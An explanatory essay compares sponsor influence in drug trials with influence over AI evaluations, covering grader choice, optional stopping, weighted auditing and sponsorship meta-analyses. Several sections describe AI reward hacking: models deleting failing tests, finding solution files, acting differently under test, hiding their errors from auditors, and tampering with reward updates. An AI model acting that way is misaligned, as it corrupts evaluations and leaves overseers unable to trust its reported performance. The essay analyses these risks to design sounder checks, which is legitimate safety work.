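# When AI systems influence who evaluates them: evidence from clinical trials and AI pipelines

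## What it means for a system to influence its own evaluators

The result of an evaluation depends partly on who carries it out. Drug companies organise and pay for many of the clinical trials of their own drugs. Companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) run many of the tests of their own models. They also use the models to do parts of that work: writing test questions, marking answers and repairing the scoring software. In both fields, the evaluated party (the company, product or system being judged) has some influence over its evaluators (every person, program or model whose judgment counts towards the result).

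Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how this influence affects trial results and testing remedies. AI evaluation is a much newer field. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by the American standards institute NIST, described consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge". Whether the medical findings are relevant to AI depends on how similar the two kinds of evaluation are, so it helps to know how each one works.

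### How a drug trial works

A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to receive either a product or a comparator, which may be another drug, a different dose, a placebo (a dummy treatment) or ordinary care. An outcome assessor then judges how each participant fared, and statisticians compare the groups on the primary outcome, the main measure named in the trial's written plan, such as survival after two years or a change in blood pressure. Where possible, the assessor works blind, without knowing who received what, because a doctor who hopes the new drug works may see improvement that is not there.

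The sponsor of a trial is the organisation that initiates it and takes responsibility for it. The sponsor need not be the funder, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide for people who write trial plans. The sponsor is generally the company if a company starts the trial, and often the researchers' own institution if academics start it. In most industry-initiated trials, the company also controls the work, often through contracts with the researchers.

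Under the current international standard, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the sponsor selects the investigators, the doctors or researchers who run the trial at each site. The sponsor may appoint a committee to review the data as they accumulate and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. It may appoint another, whose members should typically work blind, to decide whether the events that investigators report meet the plan's definition of an outcome. According to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance supporting the same standard in September 2025.

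Other parties are outside the sponsor's control. An ethics committee of medical and lay members reviews the plan. Medical journals, and the law in many countries, require the trial and its main outcome to be publicly registered before the first participant joins. The regulator examines the plan and the data, can inspect sites and records, and decides whether the company may sell the drug. So the rules openly allow a sponsor to help choose many of the people who judge its product, with written agreements and documented decisions, but the sponsor does not make the final decision.

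### How a language model is evaluated

Evaluation starts while the developer is still training the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous quantity of data. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely.

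*RubricHub* (2026), a paper on generating marking schemes automatically, distinguishes three sources for these scores. The oldest relies on human raters. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developer collects people's preferences between answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the answers. For mathematics and programming, the developer can check the answer instead, for example by running the model's code against tests. Many tasks have no answer key, though, and developers have begun to score those with rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet.

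Training a language model on evaluators' scores changes the model in whatever direction the scores push it. Drug trials have no equivalent, because a tablet's chemistry is the same after the trial as before it.

Before release, the developer, and sometimes an outside group, runs a more formal evaluation. *Best Practice* (2026) describes the parts of such an evaluation. Nine countries and the European Union produced this guide for outside evaluators through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A test case is one question or task. The protocol fixes which test cases to include, how to word them and how to score the outputs. The grader, which scores the outputs, may be a simple program that compares an answer with a key, or another language model that applies a rubric, called a judge. The guide advises checking a judge against human scores on a representative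 sample of outputs.

The developer usually then combines the scores into a figure and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or train it further. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some practices into law. Developers have therefore mostly decided for themselves whether to release a model, while a drug company must ask a regulator to approve its drug.

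### Four points of influence

An evaluated party can influence a result in four ways: by affecting who judges, what the test covers, when it happens and which results are made public.

A company testing a new heart drug chooses the hospitals and doctors that will run the trial, and it may also appoint the committee that decides whether a given episode was a heart attack. In AI, the model itself can be the judge. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell on how Anthropic trains the character of its model, Claude. Claude writes questions relevant to a desired trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. The process uses no human preference data, although Anthropic's researchers check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

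Whoever chooses the content of a test has more room to influence the result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues note that giving the comparator drug at too low a dose makes the new drug look more effective than it would be in practice, while too high a dose makes the new drug's harms look smaller by comparison. A developer has a similar choice among benchmarks, the fixed sets of test cases that the field uses to compare models. Two popular mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, come with practice questions of the same kind as the test questions, and Lambert points out that improving by training on those is very different from improving by training on general mathematical data. Developers do not disclose which benchmarks they trained towards and which they kept apart, so someone comparing two companies' scores cannot tell which score reflects training on practice questions.

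Control over when an evaluation ends is an easily overlooked form of influence. Hróbjartsson and colleagues ask that every trial plan state who will see interim results and who makes the final decision to end the trial, since a sponsor with both powers could stop when the results happen to look good. AI developers, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet the specification. Much of the rise in scores over those rounds will be real improvement, but scores also vary by chance. Lambert cites the team behind the model Olmo 3, who found that most of their benchmarks had a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 1.5 points even when the test set-up stayed the same. Developers who stop once the results meet the specification always end on a run that scored well, and part of that score may be due to chance.

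Another form of influence is choosing which results to publish. *Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015) recounts a comparison of 42 antidepressant trials submitted to the Swedish drug regulator with the publications that resulted. Nineteen of the 21 positive trials led to a publication of their own, compared with six of the 21 negative trials. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents an AI counterpart on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between their answers. A developer could privately test several variants of a model and publish only the one that did best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants from a model family with an average score of 1,200 raised the best score by about 50 points.

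All of this can happen in a well-run test. Pearce and colleagues report that industry-funded trials do at least as well as other trials on standard quality checks, such as proper blinding and random allocation. Yet industry-funded trials reach favourable conclusions about a third more often, according to an estimate cited by Hróbjartsson and colleagues. Some of that gap may have innocent causes, but a checklist that covers only the conduct of a trial will miss a weak comparator or an unpublished result. Similarly, flawless scoring code does not rule out these problems in an AI benchmark.

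### Where the influence comes from

In a drug trial, the influence on evaluators comes from people, because a drug cannot act to change how it is evaluated. With a language model, the influence has three sources, which require different remedies.

One form of influence comes from the developer, whose staff choose the benchmark, the judge and when to stop testing. This is the closest equivalent in AI to a sponsor's influence on a clinical trial, and the model plays no active part in it.

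A model can also influence its own evaluation through a role the developer gives it, such as writing test cases, grading answers or maintaining the evaluation software. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* recounts that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation. The developer decides that the model will have influence in such cases, but how the model affects the evaluation depends on what it produces.

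The remaining source is behaviour that nobody at the company chose and nobody assigned, but that the model learned because the behaviour raised its score. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. Writing correct code earns the reward, but deleting a failing test may earn it too. If deletion sometimes works during training, the algorithm will make it more frequent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this among the common problems evaluators should look for, along with models searching for benchmark answers online or finding solution files left in the testing environment. It also warns that a model's behaviour may change when something in the input suggests a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes and distinguish tests from real use.

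These sources of influence can combine. A developer might ask a model to write its own test cases (a role), and the model might write easy ones because easy questions went with high scores earlier in its training (a learned behaviour). An outsider who saw only the finished test would struggle to tell whether it was easy because of the role, the learned behaviour, or the developer's own preference.

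Any of these can cause bias without anyone intending it. Medical researchers have long accepted this about people. Hróbjartsson and colleagues define a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, and note that the term does not imply actual wrongdoing. An investigator with shares in the company may be entirely honest and still interpret an ambiguous scan in the company's favor. Lambert takes a similar view of AI developers. They tune their evaluations to suit internal needs, such as telling two training runs apart with less noise, which also makes the published scores hard to compare. Lambert sees good intentions behind the marketing, starting with the technical teams.

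A model in an assigned role can influence its own evaluation without intending to, simply by making the same mistake in the work and in the check. If a model reads "within 30 days" as excluding the thirtieth day, it may write a refund program with that error and then a test with the same error, so the program passes. Learned behaviour needs even less, since the training algorithm strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not anything in the model resembles a plan. Intent would still matter because, unlike a fixed habit, a party that is trying to get a good result will look for a way round each new safeguard.

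### What an argument from trials to models has to show

The two fields differ most in who is being evaluated. In clinical trials it is the sponsor, an organisation with legal duties and money at stake. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $21.4 million for the median cost of a late-stage industry trial. Under the European Medicines Agency's text, a sponsor can hand any of its tasks to a contractor but keeps ultimate responsibility for the participants' safety and the reliability of the data. The sponsor also wants its product to succeed year after year, so one can predict the direction of any bias before looking at the data.

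The comparison with clinical trials is strongest for the developer's own choices and weakest for behaviour that the model picked up in training. The developer is much like a trial sponsor, with a product to sell and a reputation to protect, though usually no regulator decides on release. The model has no legal duties or money, and it may have no stable aim. Its behaviour can change with the wording of a request or with the next round of training. A judge model might favour its own answers, or it might favour long answers regardless of who wrote them, and someone has to find out which.

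Medicine faces a version of this problem when applying a trial's result to patients who were not in the trial. Pearce and colleagues describe the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that a good trial shows a treatment worked for some of the people in it, but that claiming it will work in another population requires additional evidence, which the trial cannot supply. Children, for example, do not absorb and process drugs as small adults would. Cartwright's critics would assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

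With AI, the two views lead to much the same conclusion because the specific reasons for doubt are easy to name. The additional evidence must first show that the developer or the model can act at the point in question and that the score changes when it does. It must also show whether the conditions that made a safeguard work in medicine hold for AI. A public plan fixed in advance restrains a sponsor because outsiders can compare it with the published paper and the sponsor has something to lose if they differ. Such a plan could also restrain a developer, but it would not stop a model that has learned to delete failing tests. Blinding works when an assessor cannot tell the two treatments apart, so hiding the models' names from a judge will help only if the writing style does not reveal which model is which. Estimating the size of any bias in AI requires measurements on models, because percentages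 from drug trials do not carry over.

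## Why choosing the evaluator biases a result, and when it does not

Part of the effect of letting an interested party choose its evaluator is simple arithmetic, which is the same for a drug as for a language model.

### The most lenient of five graders

Suppose a developer can choose from five graders who are honest and equally well informed, but some mark more generously than others. Their leniency is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. If the model's answers deserve 70 out of 100, a developer who picks a grader at random will get 70 on average, while one who tries all five and keeps the highest mark will get about 74.7 on average. This is because the largest of five normal draws is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.163 × 4 is about 4.7.

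Each extra grader to choose from adds less bias than the one before. Taking the highest score from two graders adds 2.3 points, from ten 6.2, and from twenty 7.5. The gain from private testing on Chatbot Arena comes from the same arithmetic. Doubling the spread between graders doubles the bias. A longer test doesn't reduce it, because extra questions average out luck on individual answers, but a lenient grader is lenient on all of them.

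Choosing the evaluator can bias a result without anyone cheating. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes a strategy that Holman and Bruner named industrial selection, in which a company seeks out and funds scientists whose existing methods tend to favour its product. These methods need not be bad, and the scientists work as they would have anyway, but the literature ends up with more of their results.

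The bias disappears, on average, if the developer picks the grader at random or averages all five marks. Averaging also cuts the standard deviation from 4 points to 1.8. Using the most lenient grader may not bias a comparison between two models, because both gain the same 4.7 points and the gap between them does not change. The comparison is biased, however, if the grader is more lenient towards one model, or if the developer chose the grader that produced the largest of the five gaps. In the second case, the calculation above applies to the gap itself.

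### Stopping at a good moment

If a sponsor runs one trial of a drug that does nothing and tests the data once at the usual 5% level, it has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If the sponsor instead tests the accumulating data at five equally spaced points, each time at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. It would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if each test used new patients, but each test includes all the patients from the earlier ones. Half of the false positives favour the drug, so the trial wrongly shows a benefit about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single test. With ten tests, the false-positive rate is 19%, and a sponsor who could keep adding patients and testing indefinitely would eventually get a significant result.

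Statisticians can correct for repeated looks at the data if they know the number of looks in advance. Testing at a stricter level of about 1.6% on each of five looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. If they don't know the number, they can use an anytime-valid test, which is like a series of bets against the claim that the drug does nothing. The statistician starts with one dollar. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The statistician can therefore stop and reject the claim whenever the total reaches 20 dollars.

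*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes this kind of test for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. Such an agent inspects its own results every round, which makes a test designed for a fixed sample invalid. However, the component that tests changes to the agent's software was too slow, so Sengupta left it out of the live coding runs.

### When a model can safely choose what people check

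Letting a model decide which of its own outputs people check can be harmless under conditions that are easy to state, even though it sounds worse than letting a developer pick the grader.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. Of these, 900 are easy and 2% of them contain an error, which makes 18 errors. The other 100 are hard and 30% contain an error, which makes 30. The true error rate is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%. If the model sends people only easy outputs, they will find an error rate of 2%. If it sends them only the hard ones because those most need checking, they will find 30%, which is also wrong as an estimate for the whole set.

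Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this selection bias. The evaluator gives each output a selection probability (the chance that someone checks it), samples at random accordingly, and weights each checked output by 1 divided by its probability. An easy output with a probability of 0.05 counts for 20 because it represents 20 outputs like it.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
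| Selection probability | 0.05 | 0.5 | |
| Expected number checked | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Expected errors found | 0.9 | 15 | 15.9 |
| Weight | 20 | 2 | |
| Weighted errors | 18 | 30 | 48 |

The raw error rate in this sample is 15.9 out of 95, or 16.7%. The weighted rate is 48 out of 1,000, which is 4.8% again.

Weighting removes the bias because an error with selection probability *p* enters the sample with chance *p* and then counts as 1/*p* errors, so it adds one error to the estimated total on average, for any *p* above zero. The motives of whoever set the probabilities don't affect this average. Even if a model gave all 48 of its wrong outputs a selection probability of 0.01, the weighted estimate would still average 4.8% over many audits.

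Any single audit would be close to useless, though. The chance that people check none of the 48 errors is 0.99⁴⁸, or 62%, and the estimated error rate is then zero. If they check one, it counts as 100 errors and the estimate is 10%. An unbiased estimate can therefore be far off in any one audit, so an evaluator who runs only one also needs to set a minimum probability of checking each item.

Weighting cannot correct the bias if some outputs have no chance of being checked. If hard outputs are never checked, the easy ones still give an estimate of 18 errors, but the 100 hard ones could all be right or all be wrong. The same data would therefore fit a true error rate anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%.

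Missing records cause a similar problem. Suppose an auditor has 95 checked outputs, 16 of them wrong, and no record of how the model chose them. If every output had the same chance of being chosen, the best estimate of the error rate is 16.8%. If the model used the probabilities in the table, the best estimate is about 4.8%. An auditor who can sort the outputs into easy and hard, and knows how many there were of each, can reconstruct the weights, but only if the choice within each group was random. If the model favoured hard outputs it had got right, the reconstructed weights would not remove the bias. Reported probabilities would not remove it either if the model reported 0.5 and then picked the half it preferred. The model may propose the probabilities, but something outside its control has to make the random draw.

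### Active testing and active inference

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same method for a different reason. Checking is expensive, so Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, chose the most informative test cases to estimate a model's error from as few human labels as possible. They note that picking the cases where a model is least certain will probably overstate its error, since those cases tend to be harder than average, and that the distortion is worse for overconfident models.

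Their procedure picks cases at random, one at a time, with higher probability where they expect larger errors. Each case gets a weight that depends on its chance of selection at that step. The weight is 1 if all remaining cases had an equal chance. A case with twice that chance gets a weight of about one half, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole.

Kossen and colleagues train a separate model, called a surrogate, to predict where the evaluated model's errors are. Using the evaluated model itself would avoid this extra training, but they generally advise against it because the surrogate's predictions would then always match the evaluated model's. An answer that was confident but wrong would be treated as probably correct and get a low selection probability. The estimate would remain unbiased but become less precise, for the same reason as in the audit that found nothing 62% of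 the time. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), a follow-up, adds that the method cannot later revise poor weights from early in the process, and that these weights can greatly increase the variance.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use predictions more fully. Their estimate of an average is the mean, over all cases, of

f + (Y − f) × ξ / π

where f is a model's prediction for the case, Y is the true value, ξ is 1 if someone checks the case and 0 if not, and π is the selection probability. In other words, one takes the model's word for everything, checks a random sample, and uses the weighted mistakes in the sample to correct the total. A bad prediction model makes the answer less precise but does not bias it. In an AI evaluation, f could be a judge model's verdict on every output and Y the verdict of a person who sees only some of them.

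Zrnic and Candès also show that, for a given budget, the best selection probabilities are proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error. If we predict "no error" for all 1,000 outputs, the expected squared errors are 0.02 for easy outputs and 0.30 for hard ones, with square roots of 0.14 and 0.55. A hard output should therefore be about four times as likely to be checked as an easy one, rather than ten times as in the table. With 95 checks, this split lowers the standard error only slightly, to about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the split in the table and 2.1 for equal probabilities. In the best case in their own experiments, which included data from a survey after the 2020 US election, Zrnic and Candès needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

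They also recognized the danger of tiny selection probabilities. A model may be confident in a prediction that is badly wrong, so they mix the model's preferred probabilities with an equal probability for every item. When the model can update as labels come in, they give the two equal weight by default. For the model that tried to hide its 48 errors, with a budget of 95 checks, this mix raises each error's selection probability from 0.01 to about 0.05 and lowers the chance of finding none from 62% to about 8%.

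*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) distinguishes active testing, which aims to measure the error of one fixed model precisely, from active inference, which aims to estimate quantities such as a population average. Both methods need known, non-zero sampling probabilities.

### Sponsors who choose, and readers who know it

Often nobody records the probabilities, but the reader of a result knows that the sponsor had a choice. Economists have asked how much that knowledge helps. In *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), a researcher who always wants approval faces an evaluator who wants to approve the treatment only if it is good enough. Another paper called *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) uses a simpler version of this model that one can work through by hand.

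Suppose a drug has a 1/2 chance of working in each of two cities, independently. Its value is the share of the two cities where it works. The sponsor secretly learns whether it works in one of them, then runs the trial there if it does and in the other city if it doesn't. The trial fails only when the drug works in neither city, so the chance of success rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

A regulator who understands this will discount a success. It leaves three equally likely possibilities: the drug works in both cities, only in one, or only in the other. The drug's expected value is therefore the average of 1, ½ and ½, which is 2/3, whereas it would have been 3/4 if the sponsor had chosen the city blindly. A failure now proves that the drug works in neither city, whereas after a blind choice it would have left an expected value of 1/4.

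Whether the regulator is worse off depends on the approval threshold, which is how good the drug has to be to justify approval. The table is derived from the model of Degan and colleagues. The regulator's gain is the drug's expected value minus the threshold if it approves the drug, and zero if it rejects it.

| Threshold for approval | Chance of approval: blind choice | Chance of approval: informed choice | Regulator's average gain: blind | Regulator's average gain: informed |
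|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 75% | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 75% | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 75% | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0% | 0.025 | 0 |

The sponsor's choice benefits an undemanding regulator, because failures become so informative, but it harms a more demanding one. At a threshold of 0.7 both sides lose, because a success can no longer convince the regulator, and the sponsor would be better off if it could prove it had chosen blindly. Di Tillio and colleagues interpret the history of randomisation as one of people who distrusted each other using it to settle arguments. In a work that appeared in English in 1662, after his death, the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont proposed dividing 200 or 500 patients by lot between himself and rivals who used bloodletting, with each side staking 300 florins.

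*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares random observations with the best ones from a larger batch, as in the example of the five graders. A reader who knows that a score of 74.7 came from the most lenient of five graders can subtract 4.7 to correct for the selection. The corrected score is more informative than one from a grader picked at random, because the highest of five normal draws varies less than a single random draw. Its remaining error has a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, compared with 4 for the random grader.

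That result depends on leniency being normally distributed. If leniency instead follows an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of extremely generous graders, picking the most generous grader tends to select someone from that tail. The standard deviation then rises from 4 to about 4.8, and the reader is worse off even after correcting for the average. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases, and under it selection makes no difference to a reader who corrects for the average.

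The correction also requires the reader to know how many graders the developer tried. If the developer used one random grader, subtracting 4.7 would make the score 4.7 points too low. Di Tillio and colleagues show that uncertainty about the number tends to hurt the reader, although under normally distributed noise the reader can still do better than with a random sample. This uncertainty also produces a rat race. Once readers assume that every sponsor selects, they discount the results even of sponsors who don't, so sponsors pay for extra observations and the discount then cancels part of the benefit.

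This analysis assumes that readers reason perfectly, but people do so only in part. Degan and colleagues had volunteers in Montreal play the two-city game for money, with coloured balls in bins in place of drugs and cities. Sponsors made the self-serving choice 84% of the time. At a threshold of 0.7, evaluators should in theory always accept after a success if the sponsor chose blindly, and never if the sponsor was informed. They accepted 51% of the time in the first case and 46% in the second. Evaluators therefore adjusted in the right direction, but barely, and sponsors gained from their inside knowledge at every threshold tested. With only 18 pairs of players, the experiment is thin evidence about professional regulators, but it does count against assuming that readers will correct for an informed sponsor's choice unaided.

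*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a sponsor that pays for research with public results and decides when to stop. The sponsor stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough for the regulator to approve, or gives up if the evidence becomes bad enough.

Suppose 30% of drugs are good, and the regulator approves a drug when it is at least 50% likely to be good. If research costs nothing and delay doesn't matter, the sponsor keeps testing each drug until the regulator's belief that it is good reaches either 50% or zero. These beliefs must average out to the original 30%, so 60% of drugs reach the threshold. The regulator therefore approves all the good drugs and an equal number of bad ones. The regulator sees all the data and interprets them correctly. But approving a drug at the break-even point is worth nothing on average, so the research doesn't benefit the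 regulator.

A regulator who can commit in advance to a tougher standard does better. If research is free and delay does no harm, commitment eliminates both kinds of error. When research is expensive, too tough a standard makes the sponsor abandon drugs early, including good ones. Henry and Ottaviani find that the best committed standard is more lenient than the one a regulator would insist on by repeatedly asking for more data. If research is expensive enough, society may do better by letting the sponsor decide when to stop.

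These results also hold when a sponsor keeps the data private and can release it in verifiable form, but only if the regulator can see how long the research lasted. An AI developer who runs a benchmark repeatedly and publishes one run without reporting the number of runs does not meet that condition.

### When reward favours a different evaluator

The sponsors in these models know what they want. A learning algorithm can come to favour an easier evaluator without wanting anything.

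*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing who its users are, for instance by driving away people with unpredictable tastes. The paper calls an incentive to change the users "hidden" if the learner would not pick up this behaviour even with plenty of capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would.

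To find out what reveals such an incentive, they built a simple task. A learner predicts two numbers that scatter around zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the scatter in the other at the next step, so the learner can accept a worse score now to make the task easier later.

Ordinary training passed this test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the present error, regardless of what happens next. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Failures became common, even though the scoring rule stayed the same. A learner that happens to make its own task easier has a lower error by the time of the comparison, so the algorithm copies it. A developer who trains several versions of a chatbot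 and keeps the one with the best user ratings makes the same kind of comparison by hand.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from changes it had made earlier. This remedy worked in the simple tasks but not in their simulated news recommender.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse agents that influence their own reward process. They call it feedback tampering when an agent influences how people train or update the reward function, the program that turns the state of the world into a score. One of their hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out that it can write its own update that always awards the maximum score.

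An instrumental goal can be defined as an event that an agent can cause and that raises the reward the agent observes. One can check for such goals by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. Influencing a rater can be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action through the rater to the reward. If a model can choose its rater, that path exists, and training will favour choosing a lenient rater just as it favours giving better answers. Assigning raters at random removes the arrow from the model's action to the rater's identity, but the model can still influence the rater through the text of its answer, which might flatter or mislead whoever reads it.

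A missing path proves that the goal cannot exist, but the goal may be absent even when there is a path, because the reward may not respond. Sengupta makes a similar point about agents that produce their own training data and evaluators. Most guarantees in learning theory assume that these come from outside the agent. Breaking that assumption removes the guarantee, but the learning may still go well. Some systems that shift their own data do become stable, provided that each update shifts the data only a little.

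### How large the effect is

Theory alone can't show how large the effect is in practice, which has to be measured. The 4-point spread between graders was invented. With a spread of half a point, choosing the most lenient of five would add only 0.6 points, and few people would care. Graders also tend to share habits, particularly if they are copies of similar models. If three quarters of the variance in leniency is common to all five, choosing the most lenient adds 2.3 points instead of 4.7. Neither a lottery nor an average of the five will remove the leniency they share.

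The model that hid its 48 errors had to identify which outputs were wrong. If a model can't identify its mistakes, its choices would be almost unrelated to error, and it would do little damage even if training had pushed it towards hiding them. How well models can identify their mistakes has to be measured, and may change with each new model. Krueger and colleagues designed their environments so that changing the users would be rewarded. This makes the environments useful for comparing training methods, but they don't show how often changing the users is rewarded elsewhere.

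Di Tillio and colleagues cite a study by Allcott of 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme, covering more than 8 million Americans. Results from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, and even with so many households, the average effect nationwide was hard to estimate.

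## Comparisons of industry-sponsored and independent drug trials

Since the mid-1990s, medical researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence, covering many thousands of trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A typical study sorts trials by who paid for them and compares how often the results in each group favoured the product. This can reveal a gap between the groups, but only a closer comparison can show how much of the gap is due to bias.

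### The average gap

The main summary of this work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It draws on 75 papers that together compared over 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Sponsored trials had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other trials (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of independent trials favoured the product, about 64% of sponsored trials would.

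The gap was slightly wider for the authors' written conclusions. Favourable conclusions were 1.34 times as common in sponsored trials (1.19 to 1.51). Results and conclusions also agreed less often in sponsored trials, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If they agreed in 90 of every 100 independent trials, for example, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. Readers can avoid being misled by this mismatch if they read the data tables instead of the conclusions.

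Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for agreement comes from only six papers. The figure for harms comes from four, and its interval of 0.64 to 2.93 leaves the direction of the effect uncertain. The reviewers' search ended in 2015, and Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 version of the review in August 2026, so the figures don't cover the past decade of trials.

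Not every field shows the gap. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical trials, five of which found a significant association between sponsorship and positive outcomes. Only two of the 11 searched for trials systematically, and neither found a significant association.

Defenders of industry trials have good reason to cite their quality. Like Pearce and colleagues, the Cochrane reviewers found that sponsored trials did at least as well as others on the standard checks, including follow-up and selective reporting. Satisfactory blinding was 1.25 times as common in the sponsored trials. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias these checks do not detect.

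That conclusion assumes that the sponsored products were no better than the others, which may be false. A company about to spend millions on a trial will pick a drug that it expects to succeed. If companies are good at picking, their trials should have favorable results more often even without bias. A comparison that pools different drugs cannot separate bias from good selection. Trials that compare the same two drugs can help, if some are run by one drug's maker and some by the other's.

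### Drugs that beat each other

Heres, Davis and colleagues, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), collected trials that compared newer antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia. In 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, they replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then rated which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed on every abstract, and 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug. Among 21 reports on pairs of drugs that different companies had tested, 18 favoured the sponsor's drug.

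The title claims that olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine, and quetiapine beats olanzapine, which can't all be true if "beats" means the same thing each time. Sponsors' good judgement about which drugs to fund can't explain this circle either, because olanzapine and risperidone can't each be the better drug for the same patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine improved symptoms more than risperidone or quetiapine, and risperidone more than quetiapine. Two of the three claims therefore held up, which shows that a sponsor's result can be right, though the ranking could still partly reflect which company ran the most trials.

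Heres and colleagues also read the full reports to see how a properly randomised trial might favour its sponsor. The clearest way was through the choice of dose. By the mid-1990s there was evidence that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without working any better. Its maker's trials used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors consistently used higher doses, and several of their trials allowed up to 12 mg. Rival companies often set the dose of olanzapine too low, capping it at 15 mg when 20 mg was most effective.

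Other design choices are harder to spot. Doctors must raise the dose of risperidone or clozapine gradually, whereas olanzapine can start at full strength, so a short trial favors olanzapine. Risperidone had also been on sale for over five years when newer drugs were compared with it. Few reports specified whether the trial excluded patients who had already tried risperidone without success, and including those patients would put risperidone at a disadvantage. Some trials set out to show only that the sponsor's drug was not much worse than its rival. Two of these trials counted the sponsor's drug as equivalent if it had just over 60% of the rival's effect.

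The choice of comparator can decide a trial's result before it begins. If a company's drug is known to cause little weight gain, a trial against a drug known to cause a lot will produce a result that is favourable and accurate. Companies can also avoid testing against competitors' drugs. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which the control in most industry-funded trials was a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug.

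Heres and colleagues admitted that their list was speculative. They could show that a dose was unfair, but showing that it changed the result would require repeating the trial with a fair dose. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not think sponsors were trying to mislead. They also praised the companies' central randomisation, data handling and audits, and pointed out that the independent trials in their sample were small, one of them with only nine patients per group. They suggested that a company could ask its competitor to propose the dose of the competitor's drug.

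Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, applied the same idea to statins, which lower cholesterol. They examined 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. Among the 95 trials funded by companies, the odds of a result in favour of the newer statin were 20 times as high when its own maker paid, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high. If trials funded by other companies favoured the newer statin 20% of the time, for example, an odds ratio of 20 would mean that trials funded by its maker favoured it about 83% of the time. The estimate of 20 is rough, with a confidence interval of 4 to 93.

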